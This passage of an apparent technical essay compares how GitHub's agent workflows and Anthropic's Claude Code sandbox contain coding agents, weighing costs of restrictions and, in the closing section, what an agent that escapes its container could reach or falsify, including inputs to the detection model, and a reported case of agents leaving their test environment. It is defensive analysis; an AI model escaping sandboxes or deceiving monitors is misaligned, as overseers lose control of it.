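Many coding agents expect full access to the machine and break in a plain container. GitHub therefore gives the agent access to the host's own compilers and libraries, mostly read-only, instead of reinstalling them. Tools are harder to accommodate because GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires every local tool server to run in a container. A maintainer who starts a server with a simple command has to package it first.

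According to GitHub, the maintainer can edit the English instructions at any time, but he has to recompile the workflow each time he changes its tools, permissions or network rules. If a repair needs another repository, he also has to add that repository to a list of permitted targets and usually supply another token. Each token makes the agent more useful but is another credential that an error could expose.

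GitHub says separating writes requires one extra job. The detection job adds a model call to each run that produces output. GitHub doesn't say how long either takes, but a delay of minutes is acceptable in a workflow that runs while the maintainer is asleep, and not for someone waiting at a terminal for Claude Code. That may be why Anthropic relies on a kernel sandbox, which adds no separate job.

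The filter probably does more harm by making tasks fail than by slowing them down. GitHub's guide explains what the filter removes but not how many tasks fail because of it. In the FIDES experiments, label checks halved an ordinary agent's success rate, but those were office tasks with strict policies, so the result can't be applied to GitHub. The maintainer can measure the effect himself, because the gateway logs every item it removes. GitHub Next suggests starting at the "approved" level and adjusting it after reading the log, which is cautious in the same way as Chrome's staged rollout.

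A restriction often burdens people other than those it protects. The maintainer does the set-up, pays for the extra model call and answers the reports that his agent couldn't read. If a weakened check gets into a release, it mostly harms the library's users, who had no say in his settings. Jif had a similar problem. GitHub has taken on some of this work by writing the gateway once and applying the filter to public repositories by default, so a maintainer who does nothing still gets some protection.

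Anthropic says constant requests for approval work badly because people stop paying attention, the interruptions slow them down, and the agent can't do much on its own. These problems would also explain why users turn restrictions off. As with the wiki on Flume, users also notice a blocked action more easily than a prevented leak. This explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been checked against data on how many users turn restrictions off, or how often.

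The switches show where the makers expected restrictions to cause problems. GitHub lets authors lower the integrity level, exempt set-up steps from the filter and allow data to flow from private to public repositories. The compiler rejects the last of these in strict mode and only prints a warning otherwise. A maintainer who works alone has nobody else to control these switches, but a team is probably better off if the person in a hurry can't also remove the limit. Claude Code's administrator bans work this way, as does GitHub's strict mode if someone else reviews changes to the workflow.

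### If the sandbox fails

All of these limits depend on the sandbox containing the agent. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company's agents probably reached systems outside their test environment in July. Operators should therefore plan for the sandbox to fail.

GitHub states that its guarantees cover an attacker who takes over the agent's container completely, but that they depend on the hardware, the hypervisor, the kernel, the container software, the firewall and the tool gateway. Together, these include far more trusted code than HiStar's 20,000 lines. The guarantees exclude covert channels, as HiStar's did. The tool gateway is an especially valuable target because it starts other containers through the host's container service, and whoever controls that service can usually control the whole virtual machine.

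An agent that escaped its container in GitHub's service could probably take the model key and the read token. It should not find the token for writing the patch to the repository if, as the specification requires, only the later job has that token. The agent could still falsify what it leaves for that job, including the copy of the original instructions that the detection model reads. The writing job's limits on targets, files and the number of pull requests would still apply, as would the maintainer's review.

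An agent that escapes its sandbox on the laptop can access everything the maintainer's account can, including the keys he had blocked. Moving the registry secret to a second account would protect it from an agent that gets past the sandbox's rules, but both accounts rely on the same kernel, so a kernel exploit could still expose it. If the release script and its secret are on another machine, the agent would have to break into that machine as well.
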